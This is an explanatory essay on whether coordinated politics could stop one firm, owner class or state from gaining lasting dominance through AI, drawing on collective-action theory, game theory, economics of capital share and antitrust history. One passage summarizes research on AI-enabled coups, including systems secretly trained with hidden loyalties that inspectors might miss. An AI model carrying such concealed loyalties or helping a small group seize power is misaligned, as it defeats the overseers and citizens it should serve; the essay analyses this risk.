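# Could politics prevent a winner-take-all outcome from advanced AI, and what would coordination require?

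## What a winner-take-all outcome from AI means, and why preventing it takes collective action

A winner-take-all outcome from artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting situation in which one firm, a small group of owners or one state holds most of the gains or power from AI and rivals cannot catch up. The idea combines an old worry among economists about what happens to workers when machines can do their jobs with one among students of war about what a government would do with weapons nobody else could counter. Some writers in both fields now argue that advanced AI will produce such a winner unless governments, firms and voters act together to prevent it, and that nobody is trying to do so.

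The word "lasting" matters most in the definition, since a company can dominate a market for a decade and then lose it. Stead and Hobbs make the same distinction in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. In their account, AI must first help one actor or a small group acquire power. That actor or group must then use the power to disempower most people, and the resulting order must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Ordinary monopolies and dictatorships often meet the first two requirements but not the last.

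### Three possible winners

Judging by current market figures, the winner might be a single firm. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two thirds of AI compute (the chips and computing work used to train and run AI models). These leads would become lasting if a firm's AI improved its own successors faster than rivals could follow, or if banks, hospitals and ministries came to depend on one supplier and had no alternative. This may not happen easily, because competitors can copy, steal or independently rediscover AI capabilities, as Dasdan (2025) points out in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched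 the leading reasoning models with far less computing.

A small class of owners could win even if no single company did, because the same people can hold shares in all the companies. The relevant measure is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that this share has ranged between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries. If machines replaced labour altogether, the owners' lead would last, because people without capital could no longer build it up by saving from their wages.

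A state could win by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The winner might also be a group inside a state. Rulers have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom could refuse an order or stage a coup. Stead and Hobbs expect loyal AI systems to weaken that dependence, and to make chief executives less dependent on their boards. Ordinary citizens would also lose leverage if armies, offices and police forces no longer needed them. A leader's death has ended many regimes, but it might change less if the regime's values persisted in the AI systems that ran the country.

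Preventing one kind of winner can create another. A government that takes over the leading AI company removes a dominant firm but gives the firm's capabilities to whoever controls the government. Dasdan sees the same difficulty in proposals for a single worldwide AI project, which would end the race between developers but could also make one body permanently dominant.

### What the claim says

People who say that politics must prevent a winner-take-all outcome are claiming both that prevention needs a great deal of coordinated political effort and that this effort is absent. They tend to argue for the first point at length but take the second for granted.

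Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, described a mild version of a winner-take-all outcome to the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (Edwards 2025), he said that 95 percent of spending on AI development takes place in the United States, 3 percent in Europe and 2 percent elsewhere, so his "winner-take-all dynamic" is about countries. These figures leave out China, the most important rival, whose spending he said nobody knows. They also measure the size of the lead, not how long it will last. Johnson said that countries do not catch up very often, but he gave two examples: the United States, which went from receiving British technology to inventing its own in the nineteenth century, and China since the 1980s.

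Johnson's deeper worry is a "vision oligarchy", in which a handful of technology executives decide what AI is for, and institutions come to favor a few people, who take the income and the power. His remedies are modest. He wants to steer technology toward making less educated workers more productive, and he thinks "some guardrails" may be necessary, drawing a parallel with how regulators deferred to bankers before 2008. He does not say that political effort is missing.

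Trammell and Patel argue that if AI can eventually do all work, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital will be "essentially the only way" to keep inequality from growing extreme. They do not forecast when full automation might arrive. They expect the necessary agreement between countries to become harder to reach over time, but they do not call it hopeless.

Ali Dasdan gives the most pessimistic version of the argument in a preliminary working paper from December 2025, written with AI assistance. He holds that AI needs more coordination than states ever achieved over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. As evidence that this effort is absent, he cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which did not happen even though thousands signed the letter.

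That example shows that an effort failed, not that none existed. Stead and Hobbs are more careful when they write that "relatively few" organisations work on the problem. Whether an effort exists and whether it is large enough are factual questions, and the answers can change within months. The need for effort rests on an argument about incentives that economists worked out long before AI.

### Why groups fail to act on a shared interest

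A collective action problem is a situation in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. The standard account comes from *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the American economist Mancur Olson (1965). Olson showed that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily work for a common goal, even when they all agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Social scientists before him had mostly assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it, just as a single person pursues a private interest.

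The reason is that people who don't contribute can't be excluded from the benefit. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, including those who paid no dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide the vote, so each has a reason to free-ride on the others, and the organisation may never form.

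Suppose a law would move 100 billion dollars a year from ten AI companies to 200 million citizens. Each citizen would gain 500 dollars a year, and each company would lose 10 billion. A company that spent 50 million dollars lobbying against the law would be spending half a percent of what it stood to lose in one year. A citizen who campaigned for the law every evening for a month would receive the same 500 dollars as one who stayed at home. These figures are invented, but any measure that takes from a few large holders and gives to a whole population spreads the gains thinly and concentrates the losses, so the losers fight harder.

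Olson divided groups into three types, based on how much each member gains and whether members notice each other's contributions. In a "privileged" group, at least one member benefits so much that it would provide the common good even if nobody else helped. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but there are few enough for each to see whether the others contribute, so they can bargain. A "latent" group has so many members that nobody notices or reacts when one doesn't contribute. It acts only under coercion or with what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties for individuals that depend on whether they take part. For example, labour unions made membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations deducted their dues from the rebates that farmers received from cooperatives.

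These devices are easier to find for people who already have a position. Olson remarks that the unemployed are nowhere organised, and that they have no workplace to picket and no job that could depend on union membership. If automation removes jobs on a large scale, it also removes the places and the leverage through which workers have organised, so displaced workers would find it harder to build a movement after losing their jobs than before.

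Wide ownership does not solve the problem by itself. Olson observed that shareholders of a large corporation have the legal power to dismiss self-serving managers and a common reason to do so. They rarely do, because a small shareholder who leads a revolt takes on the work but receives only a tiny share of the return. Citizens who each held a small stake in an AI company would receive income from it but have little control over it.

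Small groups are better at acting together than large ones. Olson cites research by John James, who found that the subgroups of a bank that took action had 6.5 members on average, against 14 for those that did not. When an industry has two firms, each can see what the other does, and each keeps half the benefit of anything it achieves for both. In the governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a few companies and two leading states might reach an agreement that a hundred could not. But the two firms in Olson's example use their advantage to win subsidies and raise prices, and an agreement among the leaders in AI could equally protect them from everyone else. The member with the most at stake also tends to carry a disproportionate share of the burden while the rest benefit without contributing, a pattern that Olson found in military alliances.

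The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying exceptions to Olson's argument. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, she recalls that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", although the label overstates it, since he exempted small groups and groups with some means of compulsion. Her evidence includes experiments in which people drew on a shared resource. Letting them talk to one another reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings. Standard game theory did not predict this, because nothing bound them to what they said. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, adds that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than the users do.

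The cooperation Ostrom studied succeeded under certain conditions, which Dasdan summarizes as small groups, clear boundaries, the ability to monitor, and penalties that rise with the seriousness of the breach. Villagers who share a canal can watch the water level and will meet again next season. AI developers are also few, but they do much of their work out of one another's sight, and a single breach might permanently decide who wins. Ostrom's findings are good evidence that cooperation does not always need an authority above the parties, but weaker evidence about rivals who work in secret for a prize that only one of them can win.

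### Two rivals who can restrain or race

A simple game shows what kind of help such rivals need. Two AI developers, or two states, each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each party.

| What the rivals do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
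| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gives 4 points and restraint gives 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Better information about the rival does not help. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Racing is worth one point more for any *p*, so even a side that fully trusts its rival to hold back is still tempted to race.

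Solving the dilemma requires enforcement that changes the payoffs. A guaranteed penalty of more than 1 point for racing would be enough. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, the penalty must exceed 4 points to have the same effect. Weaker verification (how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it) therefore requires heavier penalties, which sovereign states and powerful companies are unlikely to accept.

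The assurance game differs only in that joint restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, restraint now has an expected value of 4*p*, against 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, for racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Each side wants to restrain if it expects the other to, and races only out of fear that the other will race. Inspections, open communication and visible first steps can raise that expectation of restraint. Once both sides hold it, neither gains by cheating, so punishment matters much less.

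Repetition can also sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rivals meet every year and each will race forever after the other's first breach, cheating gains 1 point this year and loses 2 points in every later year. Restraint is then the better choice for anyone who values next year's results at least one third as much as this year's. That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that each side can see a breach and is still able to respond. Repetition helps less the longer the winner's advantage would last, and a developer or state that could win outright with one successful sprint would face no later rounds.

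### Which game describes AI

Dasdan answers that AI is a prisoner's dilemma of the worst kind. He sets out five conditions that together make a failure of coordination persist:

- Several independent parties decide, and none can solve the problem alone.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking the advantage harms the others.
- Seeking the advantage pays more whatever the others do.
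- Everyone would nevertheless prefer universal restraint to a universal race.
- No one can enforce an agreement, because there is no authority above the parties, breaches stay hidden, monitoring costs too much or promises lack credibility.

Dasdan proves that under these conditions the universal race is the only stable result, and that removing one of them can break the pattern. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Whether AI meets the conditions is an open question, and one of his own arguments conflicts with the third. To show that even a likely winner should prefer restraint, he argues that a hasty winner would probably deploy an unsafe system and be harmed by it, so the expected value of winning is negative. But if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, each rival does better to hold back when the others do. The third condition then fails, and the rivals are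 in the assurance game.

The game the rivals are playing therefore depends on what they believe about the risk of catastrophe. Leaders who take it seriously need assurance that the others will cooperate, while leaders who discount it need enforcement. Dasdan concedes that some may discount it, but replies that a wasteful race would still leave everyone worse off. A party confident of winning safely might disagree and prefer the race to any deal. The parties would then have a conflict of interest that reassurance could not resolve.

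He also lists bank runs among the dilemmas, but he describes depositors who withdraw when they fear that others will, which is an assurance problem. Deposit insurance stopped most such runs by removing that fear.

Dasdan compares AI with arms control on eight dimensions and finds coordination harder for AI on all of them. For example, AI has economic as well as military value, its civilian and military uses share the same technology, and leadership in it brings prestige, whereas chemical weapons bring disgrace. Some of the dimensions overlap, since he counts the mixture of economic and military motives twice. He also calls verification impossible but later accepts that governments could track advanced chips and data centres, at least until more efficient methods reduce the hardware that developers need. His claim that barriers to entry are low is hard to reconcile with a market in which three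 companies control most of the compute.

Dasdan summarizes the difficulty in a "Tragedy Index". He rates each of five conditions 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and the index is the fifth root of the product. Transformative AI scores 3,981, while nuclear rivalry and climate change each score 1,000. The gap is a factor of four, though Dasdan speaks of orders of magnitude. It also depends on his use of tenfold steps between ratings, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each step doubled the rating instead, the factor would be about 1.5. The index is best read as a summary of his judgments. He lists developments that would prove him wrong, including a verified voluntary pause of at least twelve months by the major developers, or a global cap on compute that holds.

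### The commitment problem

Even when everyone can see what everyone else is doing, agreements about AI also face a commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a promise believable when whoever makes it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. A company that is far from making enormous profits gives up little by promising to share them. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, developers would agree in advance to distribute profits above 1 percent of world output. By the time a company owed that money, it would be among the most powerful organisations on earth. A state's neighbours would have the same reason to doubt its promise never to exploit a decisive strategic advantage.

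Dasdan cites OpenAI as an example of restraint giving way to competitive pressure. It began as a non-profit, became a company with capped profits in 2019, and moved in 2025 to a structure without the old limits on fundraising. However, ambition could also have led to the same changes.

Inspectors cannot solve this problem alone, because the parties they report a broken promise to may no longer be able to respond. Trammell and Patel describe such a case, in which the country that attracts the most capital outgrows the countries that would have to impose sanctions on it. Binding terms therefore have to take effect while others can still enforce them. Trammell and Patel see a slim hope that AI will help, by improving monitoring and by carrying out threatened punishments even when doing so is no longer in the punisher's interest. But they also expect wealthy families to preserve their fortunes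 with new ways of binding their heirs, so the same tools could entrench a winner.

Past attempts to break up monopolies, tax great fortunes and limit dangerous weapons offer a test of these arguments. For each attempt, the questions are who could block action, what changed their minds, how anyone checked and enforced compliance, especially against the strongest party, and how many years it took. Olson's reasoning suggests that small groups with much to lose could block action, but a court or a single government may also hold a veto. Penalties, payments, shocks and reassurances are ways to change minds that suit different games. Dasdan counts from 1925 to 1993 for the control of chemical weapons and from 1942 to 1968 for nuclear weapons. He dates modern deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, to about 2012, so an interval as long as the nuclear one would end in about 2038.

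## How one firm, a few owners or one state could pull ahead for good

A lead becomes permanent only if holding it makes the next gain easier and rivals cannot copy what produced it. Economists and AI researchers have described several processes that might meet both conditions, in markets, in the ownership of wealth, between countries and inside governments. These processes depend on very different assumptions about future AI, and the evidence on them is uneven. There are more than three years of records on competition between AI developers, but the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world rests mostly on arithmetic.

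### A single firm

A developer has to pay to train a frontier model before it can sell anything, but serving each additional customer then costs comparatively little. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a rival with 20 million has to recover $500. The larger firm can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that high fixed costs and economies of scale push the market toward a few firms. They add that a firm with better AI can use it to speed up its own research.

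*Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an estimate that the developer Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent 433 million in all of 2023. Not all of this is a fixed cost, since part of it goes to serving customers, but few newcomers could raise even a fraction of it. Existing firms are still gaining on one another, however. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

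How much a firm gains from AI-assisted research depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. If a developer makes its AI 10 percent better, the better AI might help its researchers find another 5 percent, then another 2.5 percent. The gains shrink at each step and add up to about 20 percent. If each gain instead produced a larger one, such as 10 percent, then 12, then 14.4, progress would keep accelerating until something such as a chip shortage held it back. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Weaker loops still help, doubling the original gain in the first example, but they help every developer with a good model. A firm would pull away for good only if its loop became self-sustaining well before anyone else's.

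The record so far gives little sign of that. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one Capabilities Index and tracks which model ranks highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

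Those figures show how long individual models led, but a firm can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead on 12 September 2024 and lost it after 96 days to OpenAI's own o1, which led for another 98, so the company led for 194 days in a row. It led again from June to November 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher. Globaia, a group that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one developer to another, so each developer held it for a little over three months on average.

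Many of these leads are also tiny. Epoch AI counts any difference in score as a change of leader. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch's index again came from different companies.

The leading AI firms have close competitors. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in their scores is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a company raised its prices sharply or cut off its customers, many of them would soon switch to a slightly older substitute.

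This record might not hold. The index mostly covers released models, so a firm that kept its best system for its own research could build a lead that nobody outside would notice. A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. If AI research sped up tenfold, a follower four months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes 40 months, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the models of summer 2026.

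A company that supplies every AI developer might be more likely to win than any of the developers. Nvidia has led in AI chips for much longer than any developer has led in models, but it too has a growing rival. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

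### A small class of owners

A few owners could pull ahead even if no single firm did, provided that capital came to earn nearly all income and few people held it. Whether extra capital raises or lowers capital's share of income depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, by the economist Brian Albrecht (2026), gives the example of firms that use 20 percent more equipment per worker when wages rise 10 percent relative to equipment costs, which is an elasticity of 2.

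This elasticity also determines how far the return on capital falls as capital becomes plentiful. At an elasticity of 1.5, adding 1 percent to capital per worker lowers the return on each unit of capital, relative to wages, by about 0.67 percent. That is less than the 1 percent increase in capital, so owners' income rises relative to wages. At an elasticity of 0.6, the return falls by about 1.67 percent, so owners as a group reduce their income relative to wages by accumulating more. In general, if capital per worker grows by a factor *k*, the ratio of capital income to wage income is multiplied by *k* to the power (1 − 1/σ), where σ is the elasticity.

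Suppose capital earns 30 percent of income at first, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.5, the ratio of capital income to wages grows by the cube root of 100, or about 4.64 times. The ratio rises from 30:70 to about 2:1, so capital's share of income rises to about 67 percent.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after a hundredfold rise in capital per worker | Wages compared with the start |
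|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 30% | 4.0 times |
| 1.5 | 67% | 4.4 times |

Wages rise in every row, and they rise most where the capital share rises most, because machines that replace workers well also add more to output. At the higher elasticity, workers fall behind owners but still earn more than before. That would no longer hold if machines became perfect substitutes for people, because a worker could then earn no more than it cost to have a machine do the same job.

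Trammell and Patel think that the world has so far resembled the first row. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also note that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Thomas Piketty, the French economist who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit, assumed a high elasticity for the past as well. Trammell and Patel think he will probably be right about the future, even though he was wrong about the past.

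Their reason is that AI and robotics could remove the shortage of labor. Extra hammers soon lose their value because someone with two hands has little use for a third. But robots that run factories and build more robots don't need extra workers, so each new one would stay useful however many there already were.

A high capital share would not by itself create a small class of owners, since everybody might own some capital. Trammell and Patel therefore use the Gini coefficient to look at who owns what. It is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The main asset of many poorer households is a modest house, which gains little from automation. If all income came from capital and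 everyone's wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, above the highest national figure on record, which is 0.63 for South Africa in 2014.

The gap would keep widening if some owners saved more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 percent of its returns while the other reinvests half. If returns are 5 percent a year, the first family is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years. If they are 30 percent, it is more than seven times as rich. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 percent. In the past, abundant capital lowered returns and raised wages, which slowed this kind of divergence.

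Albrecht accepts that AI may make substitution easier and raise the capital share, but he doubts that the share would approach 100 percent. Under the formula, at an elasticity of 1.5, capital per worker would have to grow about 9,000-fold to take the share from 30 to 90 percent, and about 12 million-fold to take it to 99 percent. According to Albrecht, investors buy more machines only while a machine earns enough to cover its loss of value plus the 3 to 5 percent a year that savers want. The fast progress that makes machines better at replacing people also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want 3 percent, the next machine has to earn 33 percent a year, no matter how many others already exist. Once it would earn less, investors stop adding machines, perhaps with the capital share at 70 or 80 percent.

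This is a strong argument against the prediction that wages will shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, but it is less reassuring about concentrated ownership. If capital earned 80 percent of income and shares were distributed as they are today, a country would still be far more unequal than any on record. If accumulation stops because land or energy is scarce, the income goes to whoever owns the land or energy, and Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to owners of natural resources in the very distant future.

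Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they respond to a tax by investing less until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from escaping to another country, but they could still consume their wealth instead of investing it. Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would slow growth and consider it worth the cost. Albrecht does not count what the revenue could pay for. A worker who loses $1,000 in wages and receives $3,000 from the tax comes out ahead. His objection is therefore strongest while people still live mainly on wages, and it weakens as the capital share rises.

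Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that human work will lose its value. In *AI and the Human Condition* he points out that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 percent do now, and that new kinds of work replaced farming. He also expects people to keep wanting art, entertainment and company from other people because a human provides them. The farming example is not very reassuring, because former farm workers moved to jobs that machines could not do, and the dispute is about machines that can do every job. His point about preferences is stronger. If people spend a fifth of their income on things they will accept only from other people, about a fifth of all income has to go to those providers, however good the robots are. Trammell and Patel themselves allow that labour's share could even rise if some important goods and services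 still required human work.

Thompson also asks why anyone should mind not owning the robots if the robots meet every material need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, has some sympathy with this and would happily live in comfort while somebody else owned a galaxy, but he worries that great wealth turns into political power. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks their unstated premises are unlikely to hold. Those premises are that humans remain the main holders of capital and keep control of AI systems that outthink them, and that whoever rules respects property rights indefinitely. If AIs could own property, he expects they would end up with most of it because they would be the best investors.

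If democracy did survive, Mowshowitz would expect heavy redistribution, and he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in material comfort. But voters might have no power over owners once the economy no longer needed their work. Trammell and Patel suggest that people might draw power from an ability to cause destruction, well short of catastrophe, instead of from an ability to go on strike. Mowshowitz agrees with the researcher Jan Kulveit that most people's capacity for violence would also become negligible next to that of machines. Even if it did not, a democracy that depended on its citizens' capacity for sabotage would be unstable.

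### One state

Rich countries have not left the rest of the world behind for good, partly because poorer countries can import their technology to make their own workers more productive. Trammell and Patel note that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about the past 75 years. If machines could replace workers, a large supply of cheap labour would stop being an advantage. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. That would preserve today's ranking without making one country pull away from all the others.

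To pull ahead for good, a single country has to grow much faster than everyone else and keep doing so. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that AI might make this possible. For example, a country might produce 25 percent of world output and grow 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. Its output starts at one third of everyone else's combined, and that ratio rises by a factor of about 1.26 (1.30/1.03) each year. The country reaches half of world output when the ratio has tripled, after about 4.7 years (ln 3 / ln 1.262), and 90 percent after about 14 years. By then it could outspend all its rivals combined on weapons, and so might gain a decisive strategic advantage without conquering anyone.

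No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 percent a year. Even if one did, how far it pulled ahead would also depend on how soon others followed. If the rest of the world reached the same growth rate seven months later, the leader's share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 28 percent and stop there. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index in that period was American. In May 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which on Epoch AI's figures scored almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from six months earlier.

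A lag that short would still matter if growth kept accelerating. If economies double every eight years, a country with a seven-month head start has an economy about 5 percent larger than that of an otherwise identical follower. If they double every six months, its economy is more than twice as large. A country could therefore pull ahead even if its rivals repeated each of its discoveries within a year.

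A country that matches another's models also needs the chips to run them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This suggests that the American lead in compute may be harder to close than the lead in models, though one site is not a measure of a whole country. If AI systems did most of the work, a country with equally good models but far less compute would have a much smaller workforce.

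Physical shortages could slow the leader down. Growth of 30 percent a year would require power stations, mines and factories to expand at about the same pace, and many raw materials lie in other countries. Trammell and Patel expect this to remain a minor limit for a long time, since natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners already own much of what poorer countries have (about half in South Africa). But that 5 percent share comes from an economy that grows by a few percent a year. If demand for copper or lithium doubled every three years, the countries that had them could ask for a lot in return.

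A rival government that expected another country to reach half of world output in under five years might also sabotage that country's data centres, cut off its supplies or threaten war while the rival still could. A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy cities even if its economy is small, at least until the leader develops a defence. The possibility of such a response makes a quiet economic takeover less likely, but it also gives the leading country a reason to hide its progress and its rivals a reason to strike early.

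### A small group inside a state

A state that outgrew the rest of the world could still be governed by elected leaders and courts, or a handful of people could control it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train systems to serve his own ends, and the army or the ministries might then adopt them without knowing. A small group could also have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

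These plans face practical obstacles. Armed forces would have to hand over real authority to AI, probably in stages and in front of officers with good reason to object. Governments could buy systems from several suppliers, and independent inspectors could check for hidden loyalties before deployment, although they might miss one that was deliberately concealed.

Sole access to powerful AI may also be short-lived. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by 6 to 7 months. Later that month it reported that GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly 1,000 dollars each. So a group that relied on exclusive hacking tools would have limited time to use them. But six months is long enough for a coup, and the owners of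 large data centres could run far more copies of a model than people who had merely downloaded it. Wider access also gives criminals the same tools.

Hadshar has separately described how power could become concentrated without a coup. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite a related argument that AI could gradually weaken the leverage people have as workers, consumers and voters. Each step might be legal and even popular. Employers would automate to save money, officials would rely on AI because it gave better advice, and no single event would prompt courts or voters to resist.

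A working democracy could still reverse this. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become politically easier as income shifted to capital. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and the public regards inequality from inherited wealth as less fair than inequality from work. Their reasoning assumes that elections still decide policy at that point, so it mostly doesn't apply if the slow loss of influence comes first.

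In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks from AI, including "power centralization", which covered both the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts who rated power centralization gave it an average 18.0 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took additional measures (95 percent confidence interval: 12.1 to 24.8 percent). Their average estimate was 11 percent if governments and organisations made practical, affordable efforts to reduce AI's risks. In a separate question, 23.5 percent of all the experts named power centralization among their three greatest concerns. Only AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher.

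Those percentages estimate the chance of catastrophic harm, which the researchers defined to include, among other things, more than a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars and a global collapse of democracy. The first two need not be lasting, so the percentages don't measure the chance of a winner-take-all outcome. The researchers present them as a summary of beliefs, and each expert may have imagined different countermeasures. Comparing the risks is more useful. For harm from competition between developers or states, the estimate fell from 16.6 to 7 percent with countermeasures, a steeper drop than for power centralization. The experts apparently thought it easier to moderate competition than to prevent the gains from accumulating in a few hands.

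They also judged that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI's risks, and that companies supplying compute were among the least vulnerable. They thought developers and governments had the greatest responsibility for reducing those risks. This complicates collective action, because the people with the most reason to want protection depend on others to provide it.

### What already operates and what needs better AI

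Some forces that could produce a lasting lead are already at work. The cost of frontier AI keeps out most newcomers, and large investors have better access to the firms that may gain most from AI. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies, whose shares ordinary savers usually cannot buy directly, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value. AI could reverse the trend by making such assets easier to price. For now, these forces give wealthy investors and large firms an advantage, but competitors can still overtake them.

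The mechanisms that would make a lead permanent require AI that can work without people. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its index, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This was a small test at one research institute, but it fits the other evidence that AI still depends on human labour.

The mechanisms differ in how much work AI would have to take over. Owners could collect nearly all income only if machines replaced people in almost every occupation, including those where customers prefer a human. A country would need robots as well as software to grow 30 percent a year. A coup would require much less, perhaps only enough AI to run the security forces and a few ministries. A self-sustaining research loop could begin once AI did the work of AI researchers, which is mostly done on computers. One firm or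 a small ruling group could therefore secure a lasting lead while most people still had jobs and capital's share of income had hardly changed.

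## Antitrust cases against Standard Oil, AT&T, Microsoft and Google

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the United States' general law against monopoly, and every few decades the government has used it against the most powerful company of the day. These cases are the closest precedent for stopping a single AI firm from winning permanently. Section 1 of the act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids monopolizing a market. To win a Section 2 case, the government must show that a firm has monopoly power and gained or kept it by shutting out rivals rather than by offering something better. The Clayton Act of 1914 added a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

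### Standard Oil and AT&T

By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90 percent of America's oil. It extracted secret rebates from railroads, controlled pipelines that its rivals needed and, according to its accusers, cut prices one town at a time until local competitors gave up. Ohio won a judgment against it in 1892, but the company reorganized itself in New Jersey, where the law was more permissive. The federal government acted only after the journalist Ida Tarbell exposed the company's methods and President Theodore Roosevelt made the trusts a political issue.

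The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906, arguing that it had combined dozens of companies that would otherwise have competed and had used unfair methods to keep others out. The Supreme Court agreed in May 1911 and upheld the dissolution of the holding company. By December, the holding company had distributed its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders. The Court also held that the Sherman Act forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, so being large is not in itself illegal.

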